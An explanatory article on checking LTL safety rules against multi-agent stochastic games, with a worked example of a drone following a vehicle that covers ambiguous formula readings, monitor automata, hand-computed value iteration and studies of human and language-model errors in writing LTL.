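# Checking safety rules in linear temporal logic against stochastic games with several agents

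## Temporal logic, stochastic games and probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to keep a rule. A model lists the system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. A formula states the rule, such as "the two vehicles never collide", in a temporal logic, a language for statements about how things unfold over time. A program called a model checker analyses the whole model and returns the probability that the formula holds. If several agents in the system make their own choices, the model is a stochastic game, and the probability depends on what each agent does. The checker then computes the highest probability that one agent or a group of agents can guarantee, however the others behave.

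### Runs and temporal operators

A model of two cars, one following the other on a single-lane road, might divide time into steps. At each step the model is in some state, which specifies the cars' positions and speeds and anything else the modeller chose to include. A run is an infinite sequence of states that the model can pass through. Runs are infinite because many systems have no natural end, and a system that does stop can be modelled as repeating its last state forever.

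Atomic propositions are basic statements that are true or false in each state. Three are enough for the cars: "collision" (the cars touch), "visible" (the rear car has the front car in view) and "parked" (both cars have parked). The modeller decides which propositions are true in each state. Formulas can describe states only through these propositions, so a formula can't restrict speed unless a proposition mentions it.

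Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines these propositions using the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and a few operators that refer to later steps. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run.

| Operator | When it is true | Example with the two cars |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬collision: the cars never touch |
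| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F parked: sooner or later both cars have parked |
| X p (next) | p holds one step from now | X visible: at the next step the rear car has the front car in view |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | visible U parked: the rear car keeps the front car in view until both have parked, and they do park |
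| p W q (weak until) | as for U, except that q may never hold, in which case p holds for ever | visible W parked: the same, but the cars may also drive on for ever in view |

Some papers write □ for G, ◇ for F and ○ for X.

Some of these operators can be defined from others. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, take X and U as basic. F q is then short for "true U q", and G p for ¬F ¬p, since p always holds exactly when ¬p never holds. Weak until is (p U q) ∨ G p. The formula p U q places no requirement on p from the moment q first holds. If the cars have parked at the first step, "visible U parked" is true even with the rear car's camera switched off.

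Most useful rules nest the operators. X visible concerns a single step, but G (¬visible → X visible) applies at every step and requires that whenever the rear car loses sight of the front car, it sees it again one step later. Replacing X with F makes the rule much weaker, because the view must still return but may take any amount of time. Two consecutive steps without a view violate the X version whatever happens afterwards, while no finite stretch of driving can violate the F version, since the view might still return. A formula is a safety property if every violation shows after finitely many steps. The finite beginning that establishes the violation is called a bad prefix, and a small automaton, the monitor, can detect it.

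### From chance alone to several agents

The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain, in which no agent makes choices. Each state has a fixed probability distribution over the next state, and the past has no further influence. Two cars following fixed programs on a slippery road would form a Markov chain. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.01 at every step. The probability of avoiding a collision for ten steps is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, and for a hundred steps it is about 0.37. The probability of satisfying G ¬collision, which covers the entire infinite run, is 0. Many safety rules therefore have a horizon, the number of steps over which the rule has to hold. For instance, G≤10 ¬collision covers only the first ten steps.

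A Markov decision process adds one agent. In each state the agent picks an action, and each action has its own distribution over the next state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-two grid. In one cell the robot may head east or southeast; heading east succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves the robot in place with probability 0.4. The probability that the robot reaches its goal without crossing a hazard depends on how it chooses its actions, so there is a highest and a lowest probability over all the ways of choosing, rather than a single value.

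A stochastic game evolves through chance and the choices of several agents, called players. In a turn-based game, exactly one player chooses an action in each state, knowing all earlier choices. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a human operator who sends a robot east or west, and the robot then chooses whether to move slowly or fast. In a concurrent game, the players choose at the same time without seeing each other's choices, and the probability distribution over the next state depends on their combined actions.

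Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, describes a Markov decision process as a stochastic game with one player, and a Markov chain as one in which every player has a single action in each state. A game with several players also reduces to a Markov decision process for one player if all the others follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state.

If the modeller has good data on how often drivers brake on this road, the front car's braking can go into the model as a probability. Without such data, or if the driver might be hostile, it is safer to make the front car a player, which may then brake at the worst possible moment every time. The probability of staying safe is lower in that model because it has to hold however the front car brakes.

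### Strategies, coalitions and the value

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after each history, the finite sequence of states and actions so far. It may be deterministic or randomised, for example braking with probability 0.3. It may depend on the whole history or only on the current state, in which case it is called memoryless. Once every player has a strategy, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, so every LTL formula holds with a definite probability.

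A coalition is a set of players who act together. To find out what a coalition can achieve, Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, turn the game into a two-player game in which one player makes all the coalition's choices and the other makes everyone else's. This is pessimistic because it treats the outsiders as a single opponent trying to make the coalition fail, even if they don't coordinate or care whether it fails.

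The value is the highest probability of satisfying a formula ψ that the coalition can guarantee against every behaviour of the others:

value(ψ) = max over σ of ( min over τ of Pr(ψ under σ and τ) )

Here σ ranges over the coalition's strategies and τ over those of the opposing side. For each σ, find the τ that does the most damage; then choose the σ whose worst case is the least bad. (The literature usually writes "sup" and "inf" for "max" and "min", because in some games the players can come as close as they like to the best result without ever reaching it.)

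A small game from Chen and colleagues shows how much the outcome depends on who is in the coalition. It has three players and four states, s0 to s3, and the aim is to reach s3. Player 1 moves in s0, player 2 in s1 and player 3 in s2. Player 1's action b leads to s1 or s2 with probability 0.5 each. From s1, player 2 can let the game move to s2 or block it, and from s2, player 3 can let it move to s3 or block it. Player 1's other action, a, leads to s1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise back to s0, so it is worse than b if player 2 is hostile.

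If all three players cooperate, the game reaches s3 with probability 1. If players 1 and 3 form a coalition against player 2, the value from s0 is 0.5, because player 2 stops every run that enters s1. If players 1 and 2 form a coalition against player 3, the value is 0, because every path to s3 goes through s2. The states, actions and probabilities are the same in all three cases.

In the formula for the value, the coalition commits to a strategy first and the opponents reply, but this does not put the coalition at a disadvantage. Taking the minimum over τ first and the maximum over σ second gives the same number, a property that game theorists call determinacy. So if the value is 0.5, the coalition can secure at least 0.5 and the opponents can hold it to 0.5.

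### Reading an rPATL query

Chen and colleagues designed the logic rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards, for questions of this kind. It is the property language of PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games. A typical query looks like this:

⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ G ¬collision ]

The double angle brackets name the coalition, here a single drone. P stands for probability, and "max=?" means that the coalition maximizes this probability and the user wants to know the maximum. The square brackets hold the temporal formula. The answer is the highest probability of never colliding that the drone can guarantee, whatever the other players do, which is the value defined above.

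If a threshold replaces "max=?", the answer is yes or no. ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [ G ¬collision ] is true if the drone has a strategy that keeps the probability of never colliding at 0.95 or more, whatever the others do. If the highest probability the drone can guarantee is 0.97, the formula is true, but it would be false with a threshold of 0.99. PRISM-games' *Property Specification* gives the example `<<1>> P>=0.84 [ F<=3 c=2 ]` in the tool's input syntax, which means that player 1 can ensure, with probability at least 0.84, that c equals 2 within three steps. A checker can also return a strategy that achieves the result, which an engineer can use as a controller.

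Queries with "min" suit events that the coalition wants to avoid. The query ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩ Pmin=? [ F collision ] gives the lowest probability of a collision that the drone can ensure. Since "never a collision" is the negation of "eventually a collision", this probability and the answer to the Pmax query for "never a collision" add up to 1.

The angle brackets also change what a threshold means. For a Markov decision process, Kwiatkowska and colleagues take P≥0.8 [ F≤10 goal ] to mean that, under every strategy, the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. With ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ in front, the formula requires only one strategy that achieves this, so it can hold even if the robot's other strategies fall short.

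Basic rPATL is also narrower than LTL, because its square brackets allow only one temporal operator, applied to statements about single states. A rule that nests operators, such as G (¬visible → X visible), needs either the extension rPATL\*, which allows every LTL formula, or a monitor that runs alongside the model and reduces the rule to "never enter the bad state".

### Why sampling runs is not enough

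An engineer could instead simulate a few thousand random runs of the system and count how many break the rule. But the engineer must first fix a strategy for every player, which leaves a system driven by chance alone. The simulation estimates the probability of a violation only for that system.

Suppose the front car can force a crash, but only by braking at ten particular steps in a row, and the simulator decides by a fair coin toss at each step whether it brakes. A sampled run then contains the fatal pattern with probability 1/1,024, so a batch of 1,000 runs has a better than one in three chance of containing no crash. With more runs, the estimated crash rate approaches about one in a thousand, which is correct for a driver who brakes at random but far too low for one who wants a crash. The value of G ¬collision for the rear car in this game is 0, because the front car can force a crash.

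A model checker finds that 0 because it takes the minimum over all the front car's strategies. It usually does this by value iteration, which computes the values by repeatedly updating every state one step at a time, since listing the strategies one by one would be infeasible. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, argues that the interplay of chance and choice is hard to reason about by hand, and that adding players strengthens the case for exhaustive analysis. One of his examples is a protocol for sharing out energy use among households. Chen and colleagues found that users could have a strong incentive to deviate from its rules, and proposed a change to the protocol to deal with this.

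However, exhaustive analysis requires a model small enough to check state by state, and Parker calls scalability a perennial issue. A simulator can handle systems far too large to enumerate. Errors in the model affect both methods. If the real road is more slippery than the modelled one, for example, the guarantee of 0.97 no longer applies.

### Origins

Stochastic games are older than linear temporal logic. Shapley (1953) defined the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit that paper with the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley also proved that these games have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state.

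*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced temporal logic to computer science. At the time, a program was usually considered correct if it halted with the right output, a definition that doesn't suit operating systems, which normally keep running. Pnueli concentrated on invariance properties, such as "two programs are never in their critical sections at once", and eventuality properties, such as "the system eventually grants every request". He wrote these with the operators G and F, which he noted match □ and ◇ in modal logic. He also showed that an algorithm can decide whether such a formula holds for a system with finitely many states, though his systems had no probabilities.

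Chen and colleagues combined the two lines of work in rPATL, first published in 2012. They took the coalition brackets from alternating-time temporal logic, an existing logic for games, and added operators for probabilities and rewards. They built a checker for rPATL on top of PRISM, an established tool for Markov chains and decision processes. This checker became PRISM-games, which at first handled only turn-based games, so a model of two robots moving at once had to let one see the other's move. *PRISM-games 3.0* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) added concurrent games and equilibria for players whose goals differ but are not opposed.

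## Writing the safety rule for a drone that follows a vehicle

A drone follows a vehicle under the rule "never collide while staying within visible range". This is a constructed example, small enough to work through by hand. It has one quantity, the distance d between the drone and the vehicle, which is a whole number from 0 to 4. The 4 stands for every distance of 4 or more. Two atomic propositions describe each state:

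- "collision" is true if d = 0
- "visible" is true if d ≤ 3

The drone therefore loses sight of the vehicle only at d = 4, and any collision happens in full view. How d changes depends on the moves of both machines and on chance, but the formula concerns only the resulting run, which here is a list of distances, such as 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, …

### Three readings of one sentence

The difficulty lies in the word "while". Staying in view could be a second duty, next to the duty not to collide. It could be a condition that limits when the duty not to collide applies. Or it could mark a period that ends for good the first time the drone loses the vehicle. Each reading has its own formula:

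- **A:** G (¬collision ∧ visible). The distance stays between 1 and 3 for ever.
- **B:** G (visible → ¬collision). Whenever the vehicle is in view, there is no collision.
- **C:** ¬collision W ¬visible. There is no collision up to the first loss of view, and no requirement at all from then on.

Reading C looks odd, but an operator could mean it. If a human pilot takes over as soon as the drone loses sight of the vehicle, the autopilot's rule no longer applies from that point.

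Reading B requires only that no collision ever happens. Its implication is false only in states where "visible" and "collision" are both true. Since every collision happens in view, these are exactly the states with d = 0, so B is equivalent to G ¬collision and the word "visible" has no effect. A drone that immediately turns round and flies home therefore satisfies B.

The same form works well for other rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a speed limit: always, if the car is in a reduced-speed zone, its speed is at most the limit for that zone. The car may leave the zone, so the formula should require nothing outside it. A drone whose job is to follow a vehicle must also stay with the vehicle, and this form leaves out that requirement.

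The three formulas are ordered by strength. If d always stays between 1 and 3, it is never 0, so A implies B. If there is never a collision, then C holds too, because weak until doesn't require the view to be lost at any point. Neither implication works in reverse, as these runs show:

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 3, … | true | true | true |
| 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, … | false | true | true |
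| 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, … | false | false | true |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, … | false | false | false |

In the run 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, …, the drone loses the vehicle once and never hits it, which distinguishes A from both B and C. A run in which the drone loses the vehicle, finds it again and then crashes into it distinguishes B from C.

In any model, the probabilities the drone can guarantee follow the same order, with A's at most B's and B's at most C's. An engineer who means A but checks C will therefore never underestimate the probability but may overestimate it, which is the more dangerous error for a safety rule.

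A small change to a proposition can cause a worse error than choosing the wrong formula. Suppose the modeller defines "visible" as 1 ≤ d ≤ 3 because the drone's camera can't focus on anything the drone is touching. Then no collision state counts as visible, so B is true of every run, including those that end in a crash. C is also true of every run, because the first collision counts as a loss of view and the rule stops applying at that step. A model checker would correctly compute a probability of 1 for both formulas.

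### Safety properties and bad prefixes

With the original propositions, A, B and C are all safety properties, since every run that violates one of them begins with a bad prefix. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010, first published in 2001) define a bad prefix as a finite sequence of states with no infinite continuation that satisfies the property.

For A, the sequence 2, 3, 4 is a bad prefix, since nothing the drone does later can undo the loss of view. For B, a bad prefix is any sequence that contains a 0. For C, it is any sequence that contains a 0 with no 4 before it. Every extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, so it is enough to detect the shortest one.

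It isn't always obvious whether a formula is a safety property, and deciding this is computationally hard in general. Kupferman and Vardi mention a shortcut due to Sistla. A formula is a safety property if G and X are its only temporal operators once it has been rewritten so that negations stand only directly in front of propositions. A and B pass this test. C doesn't, because it contains W, but the description of its bad prefixes shows that it is also a safety property.

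The requirement "reach the landing pad" can be written as F landed, where "landed" is a proposition. Like the rule that a lost view must eventually return, it has no bad prefixes, because however long the drone has circled, it could still land at the next step. But a run that satisfies it always does so within finitely many steps. Kupferman and Vardi call such properties co-safety properties.

Adding a deadline turns the landing rule into a safety property. The formula F≤20 landed requires a landing now or within the next 20 steps, so any sequence of 21 states without a landing is a bad prefix. However, someone has to choose the deadline, and a drone that lands one step late violates the formula just as one that never lands does.

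Work on robots often combines a deadline with collision avoidance in a single formula:

¬collision U≤k goal

The formula requires the robot to reach its goal within k steps and not to collide before then. This is formally a safety property, since every violation shows within k + 1 states. But a run can violate it by crashing or by being late, and the probability of satisfying it doesn't distinguish the two. A controller that crashes in 10% of runs and is otherwise on time scores 0.9, the same as one that never crashes but arrives late in 10% of runs.

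This affects behaviour as well as reporting. A strategy that maximizes the probability of satisfying this formula treats a crash and a late arrival as equally bad. For example, a robot with one step left might have to choose between waiting, which makes it late, and dashing for the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends in a crash. The maximizing strategy is to dash. The formula also places no requirement on the robot after it arrives, so a collision at the goal one step later does not violate it.

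The formula is equivalent to the conjunction of ¬collision W goal, which covers collisions, and F≤k goal, which covers the deadline. An engineer can check the two parts separately to see which one fails. But the best probability for each part may require a different strategy, so a single strategy can't necessarily achieve both probabilities.

### Building the monitors

A monitor is a deterministic finite automaton that processes the run one state at a time and enters a "bad" state at the first bad prefix. For A it needs only two states, "watching" and "bad":

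1. It starts in "watching".
2. If the next distance is 1, 2 or 3, it stays in "watching".
3. If the next distance is 0 or 4, it moves to "bad".
4. Once in "bad", it stays there.

The monitor for B is the same except that only a distance of 0 leads to "bad". *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses this formula, G ¬collision, as an example safety rule for a team of learning agents, and translates such rules into automata of this kind.

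The monitor for C needs a third state, "released", to store whether the drone has ever lost the vehicle. The histories 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 both end at distance 1, but a collision at the next step violates C only in the second, where the drone never reached distance 4 and so never lost the vehicle.

| Monitor state | d = 0 | d = 1, 2 or 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| watching | bad | watching | released |
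| released | released | released | released |
| bad | bad | bad | bad |

On the run 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, the monitor stays in "watching" for the first two distances, then moves to "released" at distance 4 and remains there, so the collision at the end has no effect. On the run 2, 1, 0, it enters "bad" at the third distance.

The monitor reduces the rule to "never enter the bad state". It also gives the engineer a finite bad prefix to examine when the rule fails. Kupferman and Vardi point out that such a prefix is often more helpful to a user than an infinite run that breaks the rule.

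### How large a monitor can become

A monitor's states are its memory. The rule G (¬visible → X visible), which requires the drone to recover the view one step after losing it, needs three states: "in view", "just lost" and "bad". If the drone has n steps to recover the view, the monitor has to count up to n consecutive steps without it. This takes n + 2 states, and such linear growth is not a problem.

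Kupferman and Vardi proved that the worst case is far larger. For a safety formula of length n, an automaton that detects all bad prefixes can have a number of states that is doubly exponential in n, that is, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. Their upper bound is 2^(2^O(n)), and for some formulas the automaton needs at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) states. (O(n) means at most a constant times n, and Ω(√n) at least a constant times √n.)

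The proof of the lower bound uses a rule about repetition. Suppose the vehicle broadcasts a stream of m-bit codes and then a marker. Under the rule, the code right after the marker must not have appeared before. A monitor for this rule has to store which codes have appeared. There are 2^m possible codes, so there are 2^(2^m) possible sets of them. That makes 256 sets for 3-bit codes and more than four billion for 5-bit codes, although the length of the formula grows only with the square of m.

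Everyday safety rules depend on one past event, such as losing the vehicle, or on a short count, so they don't need this kind of memory.

Some safety formulas contain hidden redundancy. G (visible ∨ (X landed ∧ X ¬landed)), for example, is equivalent to G visible, because the drone can't be both landed and not landed at the next step. Kupferman and Vardi don't expect such formulas to be common in practice. If a formula has no such redundancy, the automaton that ordinary model checkers already build, which is at most exponential in the formula's length, can be adapted to detect the violations.

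That saving doesn't fully carry over to stochastic games. The smaller automaton is nondeterministic, so it may have several possible next states for the same input, whereas a monitor that runs alongside a game needs exactly one. Removing the nondeterminism can cause another exponential increase in size. For games, then, monitors usually stay small mainly because most rules require them to store little.

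In practice, combining rules is a more likely cause of growth. Ten unrelated rules, each with a three-state monitor like the one for C, produce up to 1,024 combinations of states in which no rule has been broken, plus one shared "bad" state. The checker may have to distinguish all of these for each state of the model.

### How often people write the wrong formula

The sentence about the drone was ambiguous, but people also make mistakes with clear ones. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) trace their study, *Little Tricky Logic*, to a research colloquium where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

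They ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course answered questions and wrote new ones for each other, which produced a pool of sentences and formulas that caused disagreement. The later rounds used the most productive of these with 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. In these rounds, both groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong when writing formulas for English sentences, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English went better, with 15% to 24% of answers wrong.

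The most common error in writing formulas was a missing G. For the drone, this means writing ¬visible → X visible instead of G(¬visible → X visible). Without the G, the formula constrains only the first step of the run, so a drone that starts in view satisfies it whatever happens later.

A subtler error concerns F. In one of the survey sentences, a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. The corresponding wrong answer for a drone that loses sight of the vehicle in exactly one step is F (¬visible ∧ X G visible). This formula also allows the drone to lose sight of the vehicle ten times, as long as the vehicle stays visible forever after the tenth. The correct formula, visible U (¬visible ∧ X G visible), also requires the vehicle to be visible at every step before the loss. Twelve of the 57 students and some of the researchers made the same mistaken assumption about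 F.

Confusion between U and W matters most for reading C. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, treated U as if its second part never had to happen when they translated formulas into English. Someone who believes this could write C as ¬collision U ¬visible. That formula requires the drone to lose sight of the vehicle eventually, so a drone that always keeps the vehicle in sight violates the rule.

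These error rates probably overstate how often people get an average sentence wrong, because Greenman and colleagues deliberately kept the questions that had produced mistakes. The respondents also had no solver to test their answers, and 18 of the answers from the 57 students fitted another reasonable reading of the English. For example, some took "Blue will turn on" to require a change from off to on, while the intended meaning was only that the light is on at some point. But the formulas were also shorter than many real specifications.

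*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, found similar results with other groups. The participants were students at a British and an American university and researchers connected with a symposium on temporal logic. The British students and the researchers worked mostly with a variant of LTL for finite runs. The American students, who were new to temporal logic, worked with ordinary LTL.

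| Group (number of respondents) | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when judging whether a run satisfies a formula |
|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 (22) | 21% | 2% |
| British students, 2024 (18) | 25% | 3% |
| Researchers (24) | 34% | 8% |
| American students before a lecture on LTL (31) | 66% | 27% |
| American students after the lecture (24) | 63% | 20% |

The groups answered different questions, and the researchers, for instance, had no lesson on the finite variant beforehand, so the rows shouldn't be read as a ranking. But every group was much better at judging a given run than at writing a formula.

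### How often language models do

Engineers can now ask a language model to write the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from real software documents five times to each of six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, error rates ranged from 17% for GPT 5.2 to 37% for GPT 5-mini.

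Two short requirements caused a disproportionate share of the failures. One allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were right. Many had the form "if neither condition holds, the override is available", which does not rule out the override when a condition does hold. Reading B of the drone's rule has the same gap, because an implication requires nothing in states where its "if" part is false. The other requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often formalized only one half of this requirement. Such omissions were the most common error in the study.

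In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) started from LTL formulas instead of English sentences. They generated 1,475 formulas, most of them at random, turned each into English by fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the result. Five other models then translated the sentences back into LTL, and a program checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the original formula. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 68% of the time, or 69% with a few worked examples in the prompt. On sentences about a robot moving between coloured regions, it was right only 48% of the time.

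Many of these formulas are far more complex than a normal safety rule, with up to nine nested temporal operators. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. The drone's formulas are at the easy end of this range. Problems in the English sentences also caused some of the failures. The researchers reviewed the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

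Choosing the propositions is a separate step. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, a 2025 benchmark, measured how well models find the phrases in a sentence that should become propositions. The average overlap with the correct phrases was 93% to 98% for GPT-4.1-mini and 59% to 82% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. A model can still find the right phrase and write a bad proposition. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 29 badly formulated propositions, and models often put several conditions into a single proposition.

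Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and their error rates may well be lower. But "never collide while staying within visible range" is ambiguous, so even a model that never makes a logical mistake has to pick A, B or C, and only the person who wrote the sentence knows which one is right.

### Checks that help

One way to check the formula is to translate it back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Bayat and colleagues' system does this with fixed rules rather than a language model, so the translation always follows the formula. They leave measuring how much the step helps to future work. The check can miss at least one kind of mistake. Their rules render p U q as "p holds until q holds", which an everyday reader could understand with or without the requirement that q happens. If someone has written ¬collision U ¬visible when they meant reading C, the English version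 won't reveal the mistake.

Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in a paragraph or two, and found the explanations useful for difficult cases. They also recommend using a tool that draws a formula as a timeline and checking every implication carefully. A model's explanation may repeat the misreading that produced its formula.

Example runs avoid this problem because the user judges a concrete case instead of a description. Greenman and colleagues suspected in 2022 that some of their respondents would have avoided errors if the survey had also asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, turned example runs into a procedure called PICK:

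1. A language model proposes several formulas for the user's sentence, and a program adds variants that contain typical human misconceptions.
2. The program takes two of the candidates and generates runs that satisfy one but not the other.
3. The user decides whether each run fits what they meant, and the program discards candidates accordingly.
4. The procedure ends when one candidate is left. If none is left, the program reports a problem.

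In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 such decisions to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine. These figures measure how much effort people needed, not how often they chose correctly. The procedure can only select from the formulas it starts with, so it can't find a reading that nobody proposed.

Two example runs are enough to tell whether the person who wrote the drone's safety rule means A, B or C. In the first run, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, …, the drone loses the vehicle for one step and then follows it safely forever. If the writer thinks this run breaks the rule, they mean A. Otherwise, they consider a second run, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, in which the drone finds the vehicle again and then hits it. They mean B if they think this run breaks the rule, and C if they don't.

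## Computing the drone's probability of staying safe

Formulas A, B and C determine which runs are acceptable. To compute how likely the drone is to produce one, the example also needs rules for how the distance d changes. Time passes in rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. The drone picks −1, 0 or +1. It moves one unit closer, keeps its place or backs off by one unit.
2. The vehicle sees this choice and picks −1 or +1, so it always moves towards the drone or away from it.
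3. With probability 0.1 the drone's move fails and counts as 0. The new distance is d plus the two changes. Anything below 0 counts as 0, and anything above 4 counts as 4.

Suppose the drone backs off at d = 2 while the vehicle approaches. The two moves cancel and the distance stays at 2, unless the drone's move fails, in which case the distance drops to 1. (A real failure rate would be an estimate, but here it is exactly 0.1.)

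The game is turn-based. After the drone chooses, the game enters an intermediate state that records the choice, and then the vehicle chooses. The model therefore has 5 states in which the drone moves and 15 in which the vehicle moves. A model checker that counts each choice as a step needs a horizon of 20 to cover ten rounds. Below, a step means a full round.

### The product game

The product game runs the model and the monitor side by side. Each state pairs a distance with a monitor state, such as (2, watching). After every round, the monitor reads the new distance and changes state according to its table. The safety rule holds as long as the monitor never enters "bad", so the checker only has to compute the highest probability of avoiding "bad" that the drone can guarantee.

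For A and B the monitor adds almost nothing. The product game needs one state for each acceptable distance and one more for "bad".

C is different because the drone's probability of staying safe depends on more than distance. Over ten steps, the drone can guarantee a probability of 0.349 from (1, watching) and 1 from (1, released), where the rule no longer applies. A table with a single entry for d = 1 cannot hold both values, so the product game for C has nine states: "watching" with distances 1 to 3, "released" with distances 0 to 4, and "bad".

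The drone's best strategy in the product game depends only on the current pair of game state and monitor state. To use it on a real drone, an engineer also has to run the monitor on board, because the distance sensor alone doesn't show whether the drone has ever lost the vehicle.

### Value iteration by hand

Write V_k(d) for the highest probability of avoiding "bad" over the next k steps that the drone can guarantee from distance d. With no steps left nothing more can go wrong, so V_0 is 1 in every state that is not bad. In "bad" the value is always 0. Each further step follows from the one before:

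V_(k+1)(d) = max over a ( min over b ( 0.9 · V_k(d + a + b) + 0.1 · V_k(d + b) ) )

Here a is the drone's choice and b is the vehicle's. The first term covers the case where the drone's move works, and the second covers the case where it fails. The minimum is inside the maximum because the vehicle chooses second and knows a.

Under A, distances 0 and 4 are both bad. The first update at d = 1 compares six combinations:

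| Drone's choice at d = 1 | Vehicle approaches | Vehicle retreats | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (closer) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (keep place) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 (back off) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

At d = 1 the drone backs off, and V_1(1) = 0.9. At d = 3 the drone has to move closer while the vehicle retreats, so by symmetry V_1(3) is also 0.9. At d = 2 the drone stays where it is. The vehicle then changes the distance to 1 or 3, both acceptable, so V_1(2) = 1.

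Repeating the update gives these values:

| Steps left | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.349 |

The drone's probability of staying safe for k steps is 0.9^k from distances 1 and 3, and 0.9^(k−1) from distance 2. The first step from distance 2 carries no risk. After that, the vehicle keeps the drone at one edge of the permitted range, where every step carries a risk of 0.1.

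Against a hostile vehicle, the drone can stay safe for ten steps from d = 2 with probability 0.387. If the vehicle tossed a fair coin each round instead, the game would become a Markov decision process and this probability would rise to 0.644. The order of moves matters even more. If the drone moved second against the hostile vehicle, it could cancel whatever the vehicle did, and the probability would be 0.736. If both moved at once, it would lie somewhere from 0.387 to 0.736.

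### Ten steps under each reading

The same procedure works for B and C, with different states counted as bad.

| Starting distance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| 3 | 0.349 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.987 | 1 |

Under B only a collision counts, so the drone always backs off and the vehicle always approaches. The distance between them stays the same when the drone's move succeeds, and a failed move reduces it by one. A drone that starts at distance d can therefore fail up to d − 1 times without a collision. From d = 2 it stays safe for ten steps if at most one move fails, which has probability 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.349 + 0.387 = 0.736.

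Under C, the drone can also satisfy the rule by losing sight of the vehicle first, but from distances 1 to 3 this doesn't raise its probability of satisfying the rule. A vehicle trying to cause a crash keeps approaching, so the distance never rises to 4 and the drone never loses sight of it. B and C give different probabilities only when the vehicle starts out of view, where C imposes no requirement from the first step. An engineer who tested the two formulas only from starting points with the vehicle in view would get identical numbers and could easily conclude that the formulas mean the same thing.

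The two formulas also give different strategies. For A, the drone backs off at distance 1, stays in place at 2 and moves closer at 3. For B, it backs off at every distance. If someone who means A installs a strategy computed from B, the drone backs off from d = 2 while the vehicle also retreats, and the view is lost after one step with probability 0.9. If the drone's move fails, the distance becomes 3, and the same choices bring it to 4 on the next step whether or not the drone's move succeeds. The computed probability for this strategy is 0.736 under B, but its guaranteed probability of satisfying A is 0 from the second step on.

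### What happens to "always"

All these figures are for ten steps, whereas the original formulas cover the whole infinite run. Longer horizons lower the values:

| Steps | A from d = 2 | B from d = 2 | B from d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.736 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0.392 | 0.867 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |

All of these probabilities tend to 0 as the number of steps k grows. Under A, the vehicle can impose a fixed risk of 0.1 at each step from the second step on, so the probability of staying safe for k steps is 0.9^(k−1), which shrinks towards 0. A lower failure rate would slow the decline, but even at one in a million the value of the unbounded formula would still be 0.

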